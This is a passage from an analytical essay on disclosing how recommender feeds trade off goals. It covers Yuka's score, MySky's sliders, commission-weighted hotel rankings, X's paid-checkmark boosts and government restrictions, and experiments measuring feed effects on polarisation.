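They then applied the chain to Yuka, an app that scans a product's barcode and scores its effect on health. By their account, 60% of the score then came from Nutri-Score, a French nutrition label, 30% from additives and 10% from whether the product was organic. These parts had very different levels of support. Expert groups had debated Nutri-Score for almost a decade and French lawmakers had approved it, but Yuka marked products down for many additives that EU regulators did not consider harmful. Karpati and colleagues call the 60/30/10 split arbitrary and ask who chose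 it and what qualified them.

The questions about other goals showed that Yuka chose alternatives in a way users would have been unlikely to guess. When a product scored below 50, Yuka suggested an alternative, but it did not order the alternatives by health score. It used other factors, including "product availability", a fixed value attached to each product that did not reflect what nearby shops had in stock. Yuka offered no alternatives for products above 50, so shoppers couldn't find out which product it considered healthiest. Publishing the full 60/30/10 formula would not reveal any of this.

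Karpati and colleagues designed the chain for apps that give everyone the same recommendations, but it seems to apply equally to a personalised feed that promotes "quality", "relevance" or "trusted sources". They also doubt that explanations are enough, because a catchy word attracts more users than a careful definition. An app maker therefore has a commercial reason to make the definition as inaccessible as it can. They suggest involving independent experts and representatives of the public, who have an interest in making the explanation readable.

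### Why this item and not that one

Figures for a whole feed don't explain why one post is above another. In *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues start from Tim Miller's conclusion that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?". They set out nine kinds of comparison that a recommender could explain. Three are for people who receive recommendations: why the system recommended A instead of B, why it ranked A ahead of B, and why it recommends more items of one type than of another. The other six are for people who supply items, such as a musician who wants to know why one song does better than another, or why a song reaches listeners in Europe but not in the United States. Varasteh and colleagues exclude questions like "Why did that user get this item when I didn't?", because an answer would reveal someone else's profile.

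In one invented scenario, a listener asks why a music service put one jazz track first and another by the same artist seventh. The service answers that it favors artists' newer work. "Because you listen to jazz" would apply to both tracks and wouldn't reveal this preference. In another scenario, a researcher learns that her conference paper appears more often than her journal article because the system gives the paper's citations more weight than the journal's higher standing. A statement of trade-offs should show, as this explanation does, how the system settled a conflict between two goals.

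Varasteh and colleagues argue that a rationalisation made up afterwards is not a legitimate answer to such a question, because the answer depends on how the system produced the order. This standard is sound, but it won't prevent dishonest answers. A shop that invents plausible reasons for its recommendations could invent plausible comparisons too, and customers couldn't tell them from true ones. The proposal is a research agenda, with hypothetical examples and no working system. Explaining changes over time would be especially hard, because the operator would have to keep or reconstruct a record of past rankings.

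Users also need to have an alternative in mind before they can ask for a comparison. Varasteh and colleagues acknowledge that somebody looking for a restaurant in an unfamiliar city may not know of one. This is a serious problem for explaining trade-offs, since users never see most of the items the system didn't choose. The operator could choose the comparison itself, for example by showing which post would have come first if the feed had ranked only for engagement. Users might well learn more about a feed's priorities from one or two such comparisons than from a percentage.

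### Sliders as a form of disclosure

Users could also see the alternatives by switching to them. On most platforms they can influence the ranking only through their behaviour, and *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) points out that this makes it very hard to understand how to change what the algorithm does. A named slider at least shows users that a choice exists and where the operator has set it.

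MySky is perhaps the fullest example in public use. Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it for Bluesky, a social network where outsiders can offer their own feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes its settings panel, which lays out the ranking in three stages.

MySky's first set of sliders controls where posts come from. In a screenshot of the panel, 30% of the feed comes from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so users see what they are giving up as they move a slider. The second set controls the ranking, with sliders for how engaging and how constructive a post is, and another for politics. The last stage reorders the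 feed by penalizing repeated authors and topics, so MySky combines a weighted sum with reordering.

AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray, says that engagement and constructiveness have equal weight by default, and that users can turn either one down. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how much each component contributed to its position. Users can get something close to a comparative explanation by opening this panel for two posts. The code is open source.

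Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, reported more than 60,000 daily active users at the end of August. The figure doesn't show how many have ever moved a slider. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* reports that 15 people who tried Bonsai, another feed builder for Bluesky, said controls take effort. Anyone who never opens the panel gets the trade-off set by the makers' defaults.

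Even an attentive user learns less from the ranking sliders than from the source sliders. The screenshot shows "Engaging" and "Constructive" both at 0.50, but equal weights need not give them equal influence. If the available posts' engagement scores ran from 0.1 to 0.9 and their constructiveness scores only from 0.45 to 0.55, engagement would decide almost the whole order. In a plain weighted sum of the two, moving both sliders to 1 would leave the order unchanged, because only the ratio of the weights matters. As with X's weights, showing how many of the top posts each slider moves would be more informative.

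The chain of questions that Karpati and colleagues proposed also applies to the word "constructive". *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise a post's score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The scoring builds on classifiers from Perspective API, made by Google's Jigsaw unit. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reproduces Jigsaw's definitions, which are brief. "Curiosity", for example, means that a comment tries to clarify something or asks a follow-up question. Users who turn up "Constructive" are therefore relying on one company's idea of good conversation, applied by a model that can misjudge a post. MySky's makers have published much of this in articles and code, but the slider's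 only label is "Constructive".

Tech and Social Cohesion also concedes that divisions differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so the posts that help people talk across them will differ too. The slider currently has the same label everywhere.

The slider also doesn't show users what they will get out of a more constructive feed. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* summarises a six-month field experiment by Stray and others on Facebook, Reddit and X, which moved civil posts up in one group's feeds. Partisan animosity fell by about 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. MySky's score also penalises toxic posts, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. Still, it suggests that an operator should describe such a slider as changing which posts people see, and should promise calmer users only if it has measured that separately.

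Users can also trade off only the goals that designers have given a slider. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, counts "informative" and "trustworthy" among the qualities of a good feed, but the ranking controls in the September screenshot included neither.

### Values that resist a common scale

Publishing an exchange rate between engagement and quality assumes that an operator can trade one for the other. Many people think some values can't be traded this way. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. On this view, there is no correct number of extra likes that would make up for one misinformed voter, and an exchange rate is falsely precise because it puts a number on something that isn't a quantity.

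But a feed has to put one post first. The operator in the worked example was willing to give up 0.375 points of engagement for a point of quality, but not 0.75, whether or not it believes the two can be measured on a common scale. Reporting this describes the operator's choices without committing anyone to the view that a point of quality is really worth half a point of engagement. If the values are incommensurable, the same operator might reasonably give up much more engagement for a point of quality in its news tab than in its video tab. It should then report the two rates separately, because an average wouldn't accurately describe either tab.

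The objection is stronger against composite scores. Under Yuka's formula, an organic label added 10 points out of 100. If nutrition is scored out of 100 and has a weight of 60%, the label offsets a nutrition score that is almost 17 points worse. If a shopper buys organic food to protect farmland rather than for health, the app still counts that concern as health points. Somebody who cares only about additives couldn't tell from the total how a product scored on them. Showing nutrition, additives and the organic label separately would solve most of this, and nobody would have to agree on the weights. MySky could split up its "constructive" score in the same way, since a well-reasoned post without compassion might get the same score as a kind one without an argument.

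People who refuse to trade a value may prefer a hard limit, such as a rule against recommending posts that encourage self-harm, however much engagement those posts get. A limit fits their view better than a weight does, but it still involves a trade-off. A model usually identifies the posts the rule covers, and a stricter cut-off blocks more harmful posts but also more harmless ones, perhaps including posts by people seeking help. An operator can report the rates of both kinds of mistake, missed harmful posts and blocked harmless ones, without revealing the cut-off.

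## Naming who sets the goals and who pays

When an operator gives up some of one goal for another, one group usually gains and another loses. For example, a hotel site that guarantees every property some exposure keeps property owners on the site but shows guests a slightly worse list. Users who know only how much of one goal was given up for another may still not know who benefits or who made the decision.

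### Whose preferences the order reflects

In the simplest kind of recommender, the score predicts what the user wants. If a traveller would prefer hotel A to hotel B, the system should not put B first. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) calls a system "multistakeholder" if its ranking also represents other people's interests, so that B may come first. It distinguishes the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform. Advertisers are providers who pay for a place in the list, while owners and governments influence the ranking through the platform.

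These interests often coincide. Diners book through OpenTable for free and restaurants pay for each reservation, so a suggestion that leads to a good meal suits everyone. In *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, Pires (2025) cites a study by Donnelly and others in which some personalisation left all parties better off than a list of bestsellers did. Conflicts are more likely when some items earn the platform more than others.

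Travel sites are a clear case, because hotels pay them different rates of commission. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe a ranking method, tested on hotel data from Expedia, that gives each room the score

log u + α log p + β log r

where u is the predicted chance that the traveller books the room, p is its price and r is the share of the price that the site keeps. If α and β are both 1, the score is the logarithm of the commission the site can expect to earn.

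Suppose two rooms each cost €100. A traveller has a 5% chance of booking room A, which pays 15% commission, and a 4% chance of booking room B, which pays 20%. The site can expect €0.75 from showing A and €0.80 from showing B, so ranking by expected commission puts B first. With β = 0, A would come first, and B moves ahead once β exceeds about 0.78. The method in the Expedia test adjusted β to earn more commission while staying close to the order that relevance alone would give. The test shows how a site could build commission into an order that travellers would assume was based on relevance, but it used past data and doesn't establish how Expedia ranks hotels today.

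### Fifteen reasons to depart from independent advice

Commission is one of many reasons a platform might not show users what suits them best. In September 2026, the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, both at the University of Mannheim, published the most complete list in *Recommendation Power*. They compare fifteen other objectives with independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the choice would recommend. The table lists these objectives in plainer words.

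| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Direct commercial and data objectives | Earning money from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; getting users to pay closer to the most they would accept; selling recommended places; creating space for advertising; learning users' preferences |
| Indirect and strategic objectives | Keeping users engaged; shaping their perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on the company's other products; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
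| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuading users on behalf of third parties; exerting ideological or social influence; serving welfare or the public interest; keeping the platform safe and honest |

Amazon provides examples of the first group. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) describes how sellers can bid for places through Amazon's Sponsored Products programme and pay for each click. Amazon also sells its own brands alongside theirs. A 2021 audit by Dash and others, cited in *Agentic AI* (2026), found that Amazon's recommendations favoured these brands over comparable products from other sellers.

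Twitter's 2023 code contains an example of a strategic objective. Bekavac and Mayer found that it had filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. A user at the time could have read every engagement weight without learning that these filters existed. The system X released in 2025 no longer runs the code that used them.

Departing from independent advice can also benefit users or other people. Abdollahpouri and colleagues mention an educational site that recommends exercises to fit a curriculum, even if a student would rather do something else. A spam filter is another example. A disclosure that treated every departure as a conflict of interest would therefore mislead people about some of the most useful parts of a ranking.

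### Why a ranking does not reveal its motive

Outsiders cannot readily infer a platform's objectives from its design. Franck and Peitz (2026) describe an "inferential gap" between the two, and a formula in their paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, helps to show why it exists. They consider a shop that gives each offer the score v − αp, where v is what the offer is worth to the user and p is its price. The shop ranks offers by how much the user gains from buying them when α = 1, and ignores price when α = 0.

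Suppose the shop gives the user's gain a weight of λ and the seller's profit a weight of 1 − λ. If all the offers cost their sellers the same to supply, this ranks them in the same order as the first formula with α = 2 − 1/λ. Caring only about users (λ = 1) gives α = 1, and caring equally about users and sellers (λ = 0.5) gives α = 0.

If a €45 lamp is worth €50 to the user and a €30 lamp is worth €40, the user gains €5 from the first and €10 from the second. A shop with α = 0 still ranks the more expensive lamp first. The cheaper lamp ranks first only if α exceeds two-thirds, which corresponds to a weight on users of more than 75%.

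An outsider who worked out that α was 0 still couldn't tell why. The shop might have decided to treat sellers as equal to buyers, it might want higher prices because it takes a percentage of each sale, or its engineers might have trained a model to predict which lamp people like and never considered price. The ranking is identical in all three cases. Franck and Peitz point out more generally that one practice can serve different purposes, and that differences in ranking don't by themselves reveal the mechanism behind them.

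Who appears to benefit from a ranking rule can depend on whether we account for how sellers respond to it. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* mentions a reported rule change at the Chinese marketplace Pinduoduo, which gave discounted products more weight during its 2024 midyear sale. If we hold prices fixed, the change may have given some buyers a worse match. But sellers probably cut prices partly because of the rule, so buyers might have paid more without it. Franck and Peitz warn that allowing for such reactions can turn an estimated harm into a benefit, or the reverse. A platform that reports who gains from a rule should say whether its estimate includes sellers' reactions.

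Asking platforms to state their motives is therefore not enough. A company may have several, its staff may disagree about them, and a stated motive such as "to help buyers find good value" fits almost any rule. It is more useful to ask for facts that bear on motive: what each party would earn under the settings the company considered, who proposed the change, and which alternatives the company rejected. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, similarly argues that outsiders must examine each case, with access to the platform's data and algorithms, to detect whether a platform favours its own products.

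A stated motive is still useful if it is specific enough to check. In October 2024 Etsy began giving search priority to eligible US domestic listings with shipping charges below six dollars. If Etsy said that it wanted buyers to pay the lowest total price, anyone could see that the rule doesn't always serve that goal. A $17 mug with $7 shipping costs $24 and would miss the priority, while a $20 mug with $5 shipping costs $25 and could get it. If Etsy said instead that high shipping charges make buyers abandon their purchases, it could support that with sales data.

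### Paying for reach

X is the best-documented case of a subscription that affected ranking. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the code from 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed the account and by 2 for viewers who did not. Posts from other accounts could normally reach viewers who didn't follow them only if somebody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author, but paying accounts were exempt from this requirement. Creators eligible to sell subscriptions got smaller multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3.

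These boosts are either gone from the 2025 release or remain in code that no longer runs. But the ranking model still receives data on whether an author has the checkmark, and nobody outside X knows whether this raises, lowers or barely changes paying authors' scores. If the earlier boosts helped paying accounts build larger and more active audiences, a model trained on that history might continue to favour them without anyone at X intending it.

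The release also includes an older recommendation service that puts paying authors first by default, and X's released code for push notifications still calls it. A sentence about the feed alone would leave this out.

X could measure how much a checkmark affects a post's place in the feed by scoring the same posts with and without it. Bekavac and Mayer include this test among the things researchers should request. X could easily give users the result in a sentence, such as "Paying for a checkmark raises a post by two places on average". Users would learn almost nothing from "We consider verification status among many signals", which would be true whatever the size or direction of the effect.

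Subscriptions that can boost a user's posts are harder to label than ordinary advertising. A seller who bids for a click pays for one placement, which the site can mark as sponsored. A subscriber pays a flat fee that may affect every post, without paying to promote any particular one. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that posts boosted this way should count as advertisements, though the law is unsettled.

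A platform's ranking can also be influenced by its wish to pay less for the items it recommends. In a theoretical model by the economist Marc Bourreau, a streaming service steers listeners towards cheaper content, or credibly threatens to, so that suppliers accept lower royalties. The model shows that a service could profit from this strategy, but not that any particular service uses it. Nobody pays for placement in the model, so the service could truthfully say that "no one can pay to be recommended". A disclosure of financial interests should therefore cover what the platform pays for items as well as what it receives.

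### Owners and staff

An owner can change what people see without touching the ranking formula. A former Twitter executive told Michigan Public (2023) that they understood staff had drastically cut back visibility filters "at Elon Musk's direction". The filters had limited the reach of Russian government accounts, including former president Dmitry Medvedev's, and of state-affiliated media from countries that restrict access to information. This evidence is second-hand, because the executive heard it from current and former employees and from people observing the situation. If it is accurate, those accounts could have gained reach while every published ranking weight remained correct.

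Owners may also influence the models that judge posts. In June 2025 Musk invited users to reply with "divisive facts" to help train Grok. Outsiders cannot know whether the replies affected the labels Grok gives to posts, such as "spam". Still, a user who strongly likes or dislikes Musk would probably want to know that his company's model assigns them.

Companies can also use lists to give certain posts special treatment. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code refers to an internal table of "evergreen" content, which can enter the pool of candidates for the For You feed by extra routes. These routes are switched off by default in the code, but X could have switched them on. The release doesn't include the selection criteria or the process that fills the table. The entries could come from an editor, a model or a business partner, and users might reasonably feel differently about each.

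### Governments

Governments can order a platform to restrict particular posts, and X now tells some authors when this has happened. In August 2026, X introduced a settings tool called Under the Hood, which shows authors the labels that might limit their reach, and it extended the tool on 21 September (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The tool now lists the affected posts and the country that asked for the restriction, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). Most companies publish only totals of government requests, according to Сизов's *X повідомлятиме користувачів, коли уряди змушують його обмежувати їхні публікації* (2026).

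This is an improvement because authors can tell a legal restriction from a decision by X or a post that simply did badly. Its main weakness is that only some people can get the information. Begeek reports that an account must be more than a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. The data come as a JSON file, a format meant for software, and Сизов suggests that people without technical knowledge ask a chatbot to explain it. Somebody who reads X every day but rarely posts can't use the tool, and no reader learns from an author's file what is missing from their feed.

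The notices may also leave out which authority made the request and on what grounds. IANS's *X will make govt content takedown requests more transparent* (2026) reported in August that X planned to disclose the agency and, where available, the legal justification. Begeek and Сизов, describing the version that followed, mention only the country and the posts. If the notices do omit the authority and grounds, the post's author couldn't tell a court ruling on hate speech from a ministry's demand during an election.

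Some orders come with a ban on talking about them. In *About country withheld content*, X promises to notify affected users unless the law prevents it, for example because a court has sealed the order. During a dispute in India in 2024, X notified the affected accounts but said that legal restrictions stopped it from publishing the order itself (The Washington Times, 2024). An empty file therefore doesn't prove that no government has intervened. A platform could say this beside the notice and publish the number of secret orders where the law allows.

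Twitter had already tried notices for readers before it became X. Madhyamam Online's *Twitter to tell when local law demands blocking content, account* describes how Twitter changed its messages so that people who came across a withheld tweet could see whether it had been withheld because of a legal demand, such as a court order, or under local law. Such a message works when a reader tries to open a withheld tweet, but not when the ranking has moved a tweet from tenth place to two-hundredth, because the reader never reaches it. For demotions, a monthly count on the feed's settings page would be more practical, such as "Legal orders in your country reduced the reach of 340 posts last month".

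Governments can also influence the whole ranking. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* reports that Chinese initiatives on e-commerce in 2026 call for platforms to give more weight to product quality and service reputation when they allocate traffic. If a marketplace follows them, the change affects every seller, and a notice on individual products would not reveal it. Buyers would learn of it only if the marketplace cited the government's policy as a reason for the weights in its general description of its ranking.

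### What to put in the disclosure

A recommender system should tell users who sets the goals of its ranking, who pays, which legal orders affect the ranking, and who can override it manually. It should name the body that sets the goals, such as a product committee or a parent company, and any outside supplier whose model evaluates the items. It need not name individual engineers, who might face harassment and usually don't make the final decision.

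For payments, the operator can rank the same items with the commercial terms removed, which produces a comparison feed, and report how far the two differ. Manual changes call for a log with the date, the reason and the role of the person who made them. Users need only a summary, while an auditor could check the entries. The hotel site in the earlier example might write the following, with invented figures:

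> Our parent company's pricing committee sets the goals for this ranking and last changed them on 3 November 2026. Hotels pay us between 10% and 25% of each booking, and those that pay more rank higher. This changes the first hotel you see in about one search in eight. Hotels cannot buy a higher place in any other way. Courts have ordered us to hide 14 hotels, and we may be under other orders that we are not allowed to mention. Six employees can move or remove a hotel by hand. They did so 60 times last month, including 52 times because of suspected fraud.

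A warning such as "Commission may influence ranking" would be no substitute for the third sentence, because people who see such warnings everywhere have no reason to take notice of them.

### Whether users will object

An early worry in research on multistakeholder recommendation was that users would object if they learned that a system played down their preferences for somebody else's benefit. The worry is plausible, and existing evidence doesn't rule it out. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite two studies, one of online workers and one of customers who received recommendations by email. Both found that taking profit into account raised average revenue without a significant loss of satisfaction. But the studies compared different recommendations, not different disclosures, and people may be satisfied with a list because they don't know how the company chose it.

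The worry is a better argument for disclosure than against it. If customers accept a ranking only while they don't know whom it serves, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they agree to it. Once they knew, some would stay, some would look further down the list, and others would leave. Disclosure is supposed to help them make these decisions.

Users could also overreact. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe a simulation based on film ratings, with invented profits averaging $2 per film. Moving profitable films up the list, but only those with a predicted rating above 4.5 out of 5, raised the average profit per user by more than half and reduced accuracy very little. A user told only that "we promote films that earn us more" might imagine something much worse. This is a reason to publish the size of the effect along with the admission. The risk of overreaction also gives operators some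 incentive to be precise when the effect is small, though an operator with a large effect would have a strong reason to stay vague.

A company that discloses its goals may lose customers to rivals that don't. A hotel site that admits to favouring hotels that pay high commissions could lose customers to a site that favours them more strongly without saying so, and those customers would get worse recommendations. This is a reason to ask every site the same questions rather than rely on voluntary disclosure.

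## Reporting effects on public discourse

An operator can look up its own goals, payments and manual changes, but it has to measure how its ranking affects political debate. Every such measurement compares the ranking with an alternative, so the claim that a feed makes people angrier is incomplete unless the operator specifies which other feed it was compared with.

### What a comparison feed can show

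Researchers use a comparison feed, which ranks the same items differently, to find out what the actual ranking changes. On X, the chronological Following feed is the obvious choice. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension in 2023 to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in the Following feed and in the algorithmic feed.

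| Share of posts | For You feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| From entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| From political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| With conservative content | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| With liberal content | 33.0% | 32.0% |

These figures may overstate how much X demotes news, because news organisations probably post more often than most people do, and a chronological feed gives frequent posters more space. The For You feed also includes accounts that the person doesn't follow, so the two feeds differ in their pool of posts as well as in their order. An operator could separate these effects by adding a third feed that ranks only posts from followed accounts.

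Effects on people are harder to measure, because the same person can't use only one feed and only the other over the same summer. People who have chosen the chronological feed also differ from those who haven't. In this study, they were more likely to have a college education (63% to 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% to 68%). Comparing the two groups' opinions wouldn't have separated the feed's influence from these differences, so the researchers assigned people to a feed at random, which makes the groups similar on average before the experiment starts.

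### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues paid active X users in the United States to stay on an assigned feed, either chronological or ranked by X, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately test the effects of switching to X's ranked feed and of switching away from it.

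Switching from the chronological feed to For You moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to For You considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

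The researchers' explanation is that people who started using the ranking followed more conservative activists and kept seeing their posts whichever feed they used. In a small subsample, conservative accounts' share of the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to For You than for those who had not. Moving to a chronological feed may therefore not undo the effects of an earlier ranking. The main weakness is that the result for starting to use the ranking comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had opted out of X's default feed and may react differently from other users.

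Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram were more reassuring, with no detectable effect on polarisation (Stray, Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Related experiments minimised reshared posts, moved down posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the chronological experiment tested only what happens when people stop using the ranking, which made little difference on X either. This may explain why the results differ, but so may differences between the platforms. Settling the question would require testing what happens when people start using the ranking on Facebook and Instagram.

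### Comparing with a less hostile feed

Researchers can also compare the actual ranking with one designed to do less harm. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a browser extension can intercept and reorder posts before they appear, without the platform's help. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and others used this method on X to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed. According to Stray and colleagues, ten days with fewer such posts near the top reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

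Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X in the six-month experiment mentioned earlier, which ran around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. The first moved constructive posts up, and the second also moved toxic posts down. The third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, the fourth added posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

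Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. The result was significant at the 5% level, but the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Two alternatives had significant effects on their own: adding news (0.044) and moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down (0.042).

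Participants also spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X. This suggests that X could have increased time spent while reducing polarisation, which would mean its ranking was not on the Pareto frontier between the two. But people in the alternative groups, mainly those who received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

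Of the 17,095 people who installed the experiment's extension, just over half kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

These experiments show that a feed's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. X's ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarisation compared with a chronological feed, but raised it by about two points compared with a feed that moved hostile posts down. The studies took place in different years with different people, so the figures are not directly comparable, but both findings can be true. An operator that published only the first finding would leave out the more useful fact that a less polarising feed was possible.

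### Divisive posts and misinformation

According to Li and Gao, a 2025 audit of Twitter by Milli and others found that the ranked timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. Stray and colleagues add that users felt angry or sad when they read the political tweets it recommended. These findings are compatible with the null results on polarisation, because a post can upset someone without measurably changing what they think of the other party. They also suggest another useful comparison, between what the feed shows and what users say they want from it, which the Stanford study of values on X also made.

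Li and Gao studied misinformation through simulation because outsiders cannot change X's weights and observe the effects. They rebuilt the 2023 ranking from the published code and fitted the simulation to a collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They then labelled tweets by the reputation of the news sites they linked to and tested how far different scoring rules would spread those tweets.

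When Li and Gao used X's 2026 weights in a simulation where a typical tweet gets about 100 exposures, low-credibility tweets gained 0.8 exposures relative to high-credibility ones. The standard error was 0.71, so the true change could easily be zero. The order of the tweets also barely changed, but low-credibility tweets lost about 38 exposures relative to high-credibility ones under a rule that held back tweets unlikely to attract replies or quotes.

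X could not cite this as proof that its new weights have no effect on misinformation. The simulation predicts only likes, replies, reposts and quotes. It leaves out copied links, which have the largest positive weight in X's formula, and reports, which have the largest negative weight. The labels also apply to websites rather than claims. Li and Gao used a language model to judge the claims in 400 tweets, and found that the stricter rule moved misleading tweets down slightly less than other tweets.

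The study also shows how a true statement about misinformation can mislead. Among the labelled original tweets, those that linked to low-credibility sites averaged a third as many views on X as those that linked to high-credibility sites. X could therefore say that posts from reliable sources get three times as much attention. A critic could reply that X shows unreliable sources more than it would under a rule that required replies. Users need both figures, because the first depends partly on which accounts have large audiences and the second on a choice that X could change.

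### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

Counting bad posts can also miss harm that comes from repetition. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns a feed that keeps recommending videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched them. The case is about mental health, but an operator reporting on political content would face the same problem of measuring repetition.

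The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or take effective measures against it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that both duties come from the DSA's rules on systemic risk and that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and studied roughly 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. The officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They say that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Commission, this happens to the button because the algorithm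 prioritizes viewing time over users' requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal.

TikTok disputes the findings. A spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which credits The Record for the quotes. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

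Outsiders cannot yet judge how many more of these videos people see than they would if TikTok ignored viewing time. Officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and the Commission's announcement gives no effect size or comparison feed.

TikTok may already have some relevant data. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin recounts, an internal review found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing this group with other users could show how well the changes worked. But an operator with good reason to think that a safeguard protects people should not withhold it from some of them to get a cleaner measurement.

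### A notice for users

A notice about effects on discourse should give the size of the effect, the comparison, the uncertainty and the date. X could base one on the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues:

> Between July and September 2023, independent researchers tested whether this feed affects political views in the United States. They studied about 1,200 people who had been reading posts in time order, and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to the For You feed for seven weeks. Afterwards, 25% of those who moved thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed in time order. The true difference is probably between 1 and 10 percentage points. In a separate group, people who moved from For You to time order did not clearly change their views. The researchers found no effect on how much more people liked their own party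 than the other one. Posts from news organisations made up 11% of the For You feed, compared with 27% of the feed in time order. We have replaced much of the ranking since 2023, so its effects today may be different. We last updated this notice on 5 December 2026.

The notice uses a single survey question because few users would understand 0.12 standard deviations. An operator that runs its own test should choose the question before it sees the answers, since it could otherwise pick the one whose answers changed least. The sentence about returning to chronological order is there to warn users that leaving the feed may not undo its effects. X could also add the result from Piccardi's experiment, so that users learn about a less hostile feed as well as the chronological one.

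### Whether the effects are too small or too disputed

The same effect can sound trivial or important depending on how it is described, which is a reason for operators to report the change in points and not only an adjective such as "small". Stray and colleagues found an average fall in affective polarisation of 1.5 points. That would move someone in the middle of the group past only about 1% of the others, which an operator could consider too small to mention. They also point out that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the same fall reverses about two and a half years of the increase.

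Small effects can also add up across a large audience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra estimates that 54 to 55 million American adults use X. The 5.5-point difference on the Trump question may not apply to all of them, because it comes from active users who had opted out of the default feed. Multiplying the two figures therefore doesn't show that X changed three million minds.

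Experiments on individuals could also understate the effect of changing the ranking for everyone. If a platform rewarded constructive posts across its service, politicians and journalists might write more of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to reduce polarisation further, but their experiment could not test this. An operator could learn more by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and comparing them with regions where it stayed the same.

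Experts also disagree about what the results mean. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the shift on X may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative content in that time and place. This is a good reason for a notice not to imply that X set out to make people more conservative, but X can still report the difference the researchers measured.

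The notice should also report null results and their uncertainty. "We found no effect" could mean that a large study estimated the effect as very close to zero, or that a small study would have missed all but a very large effect. Gauthier and colleagues could rule out all but very small effects on partisanship and affective polarisation, and users learn much more from that than from a statement that no effect was found.

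### What an average means for one user

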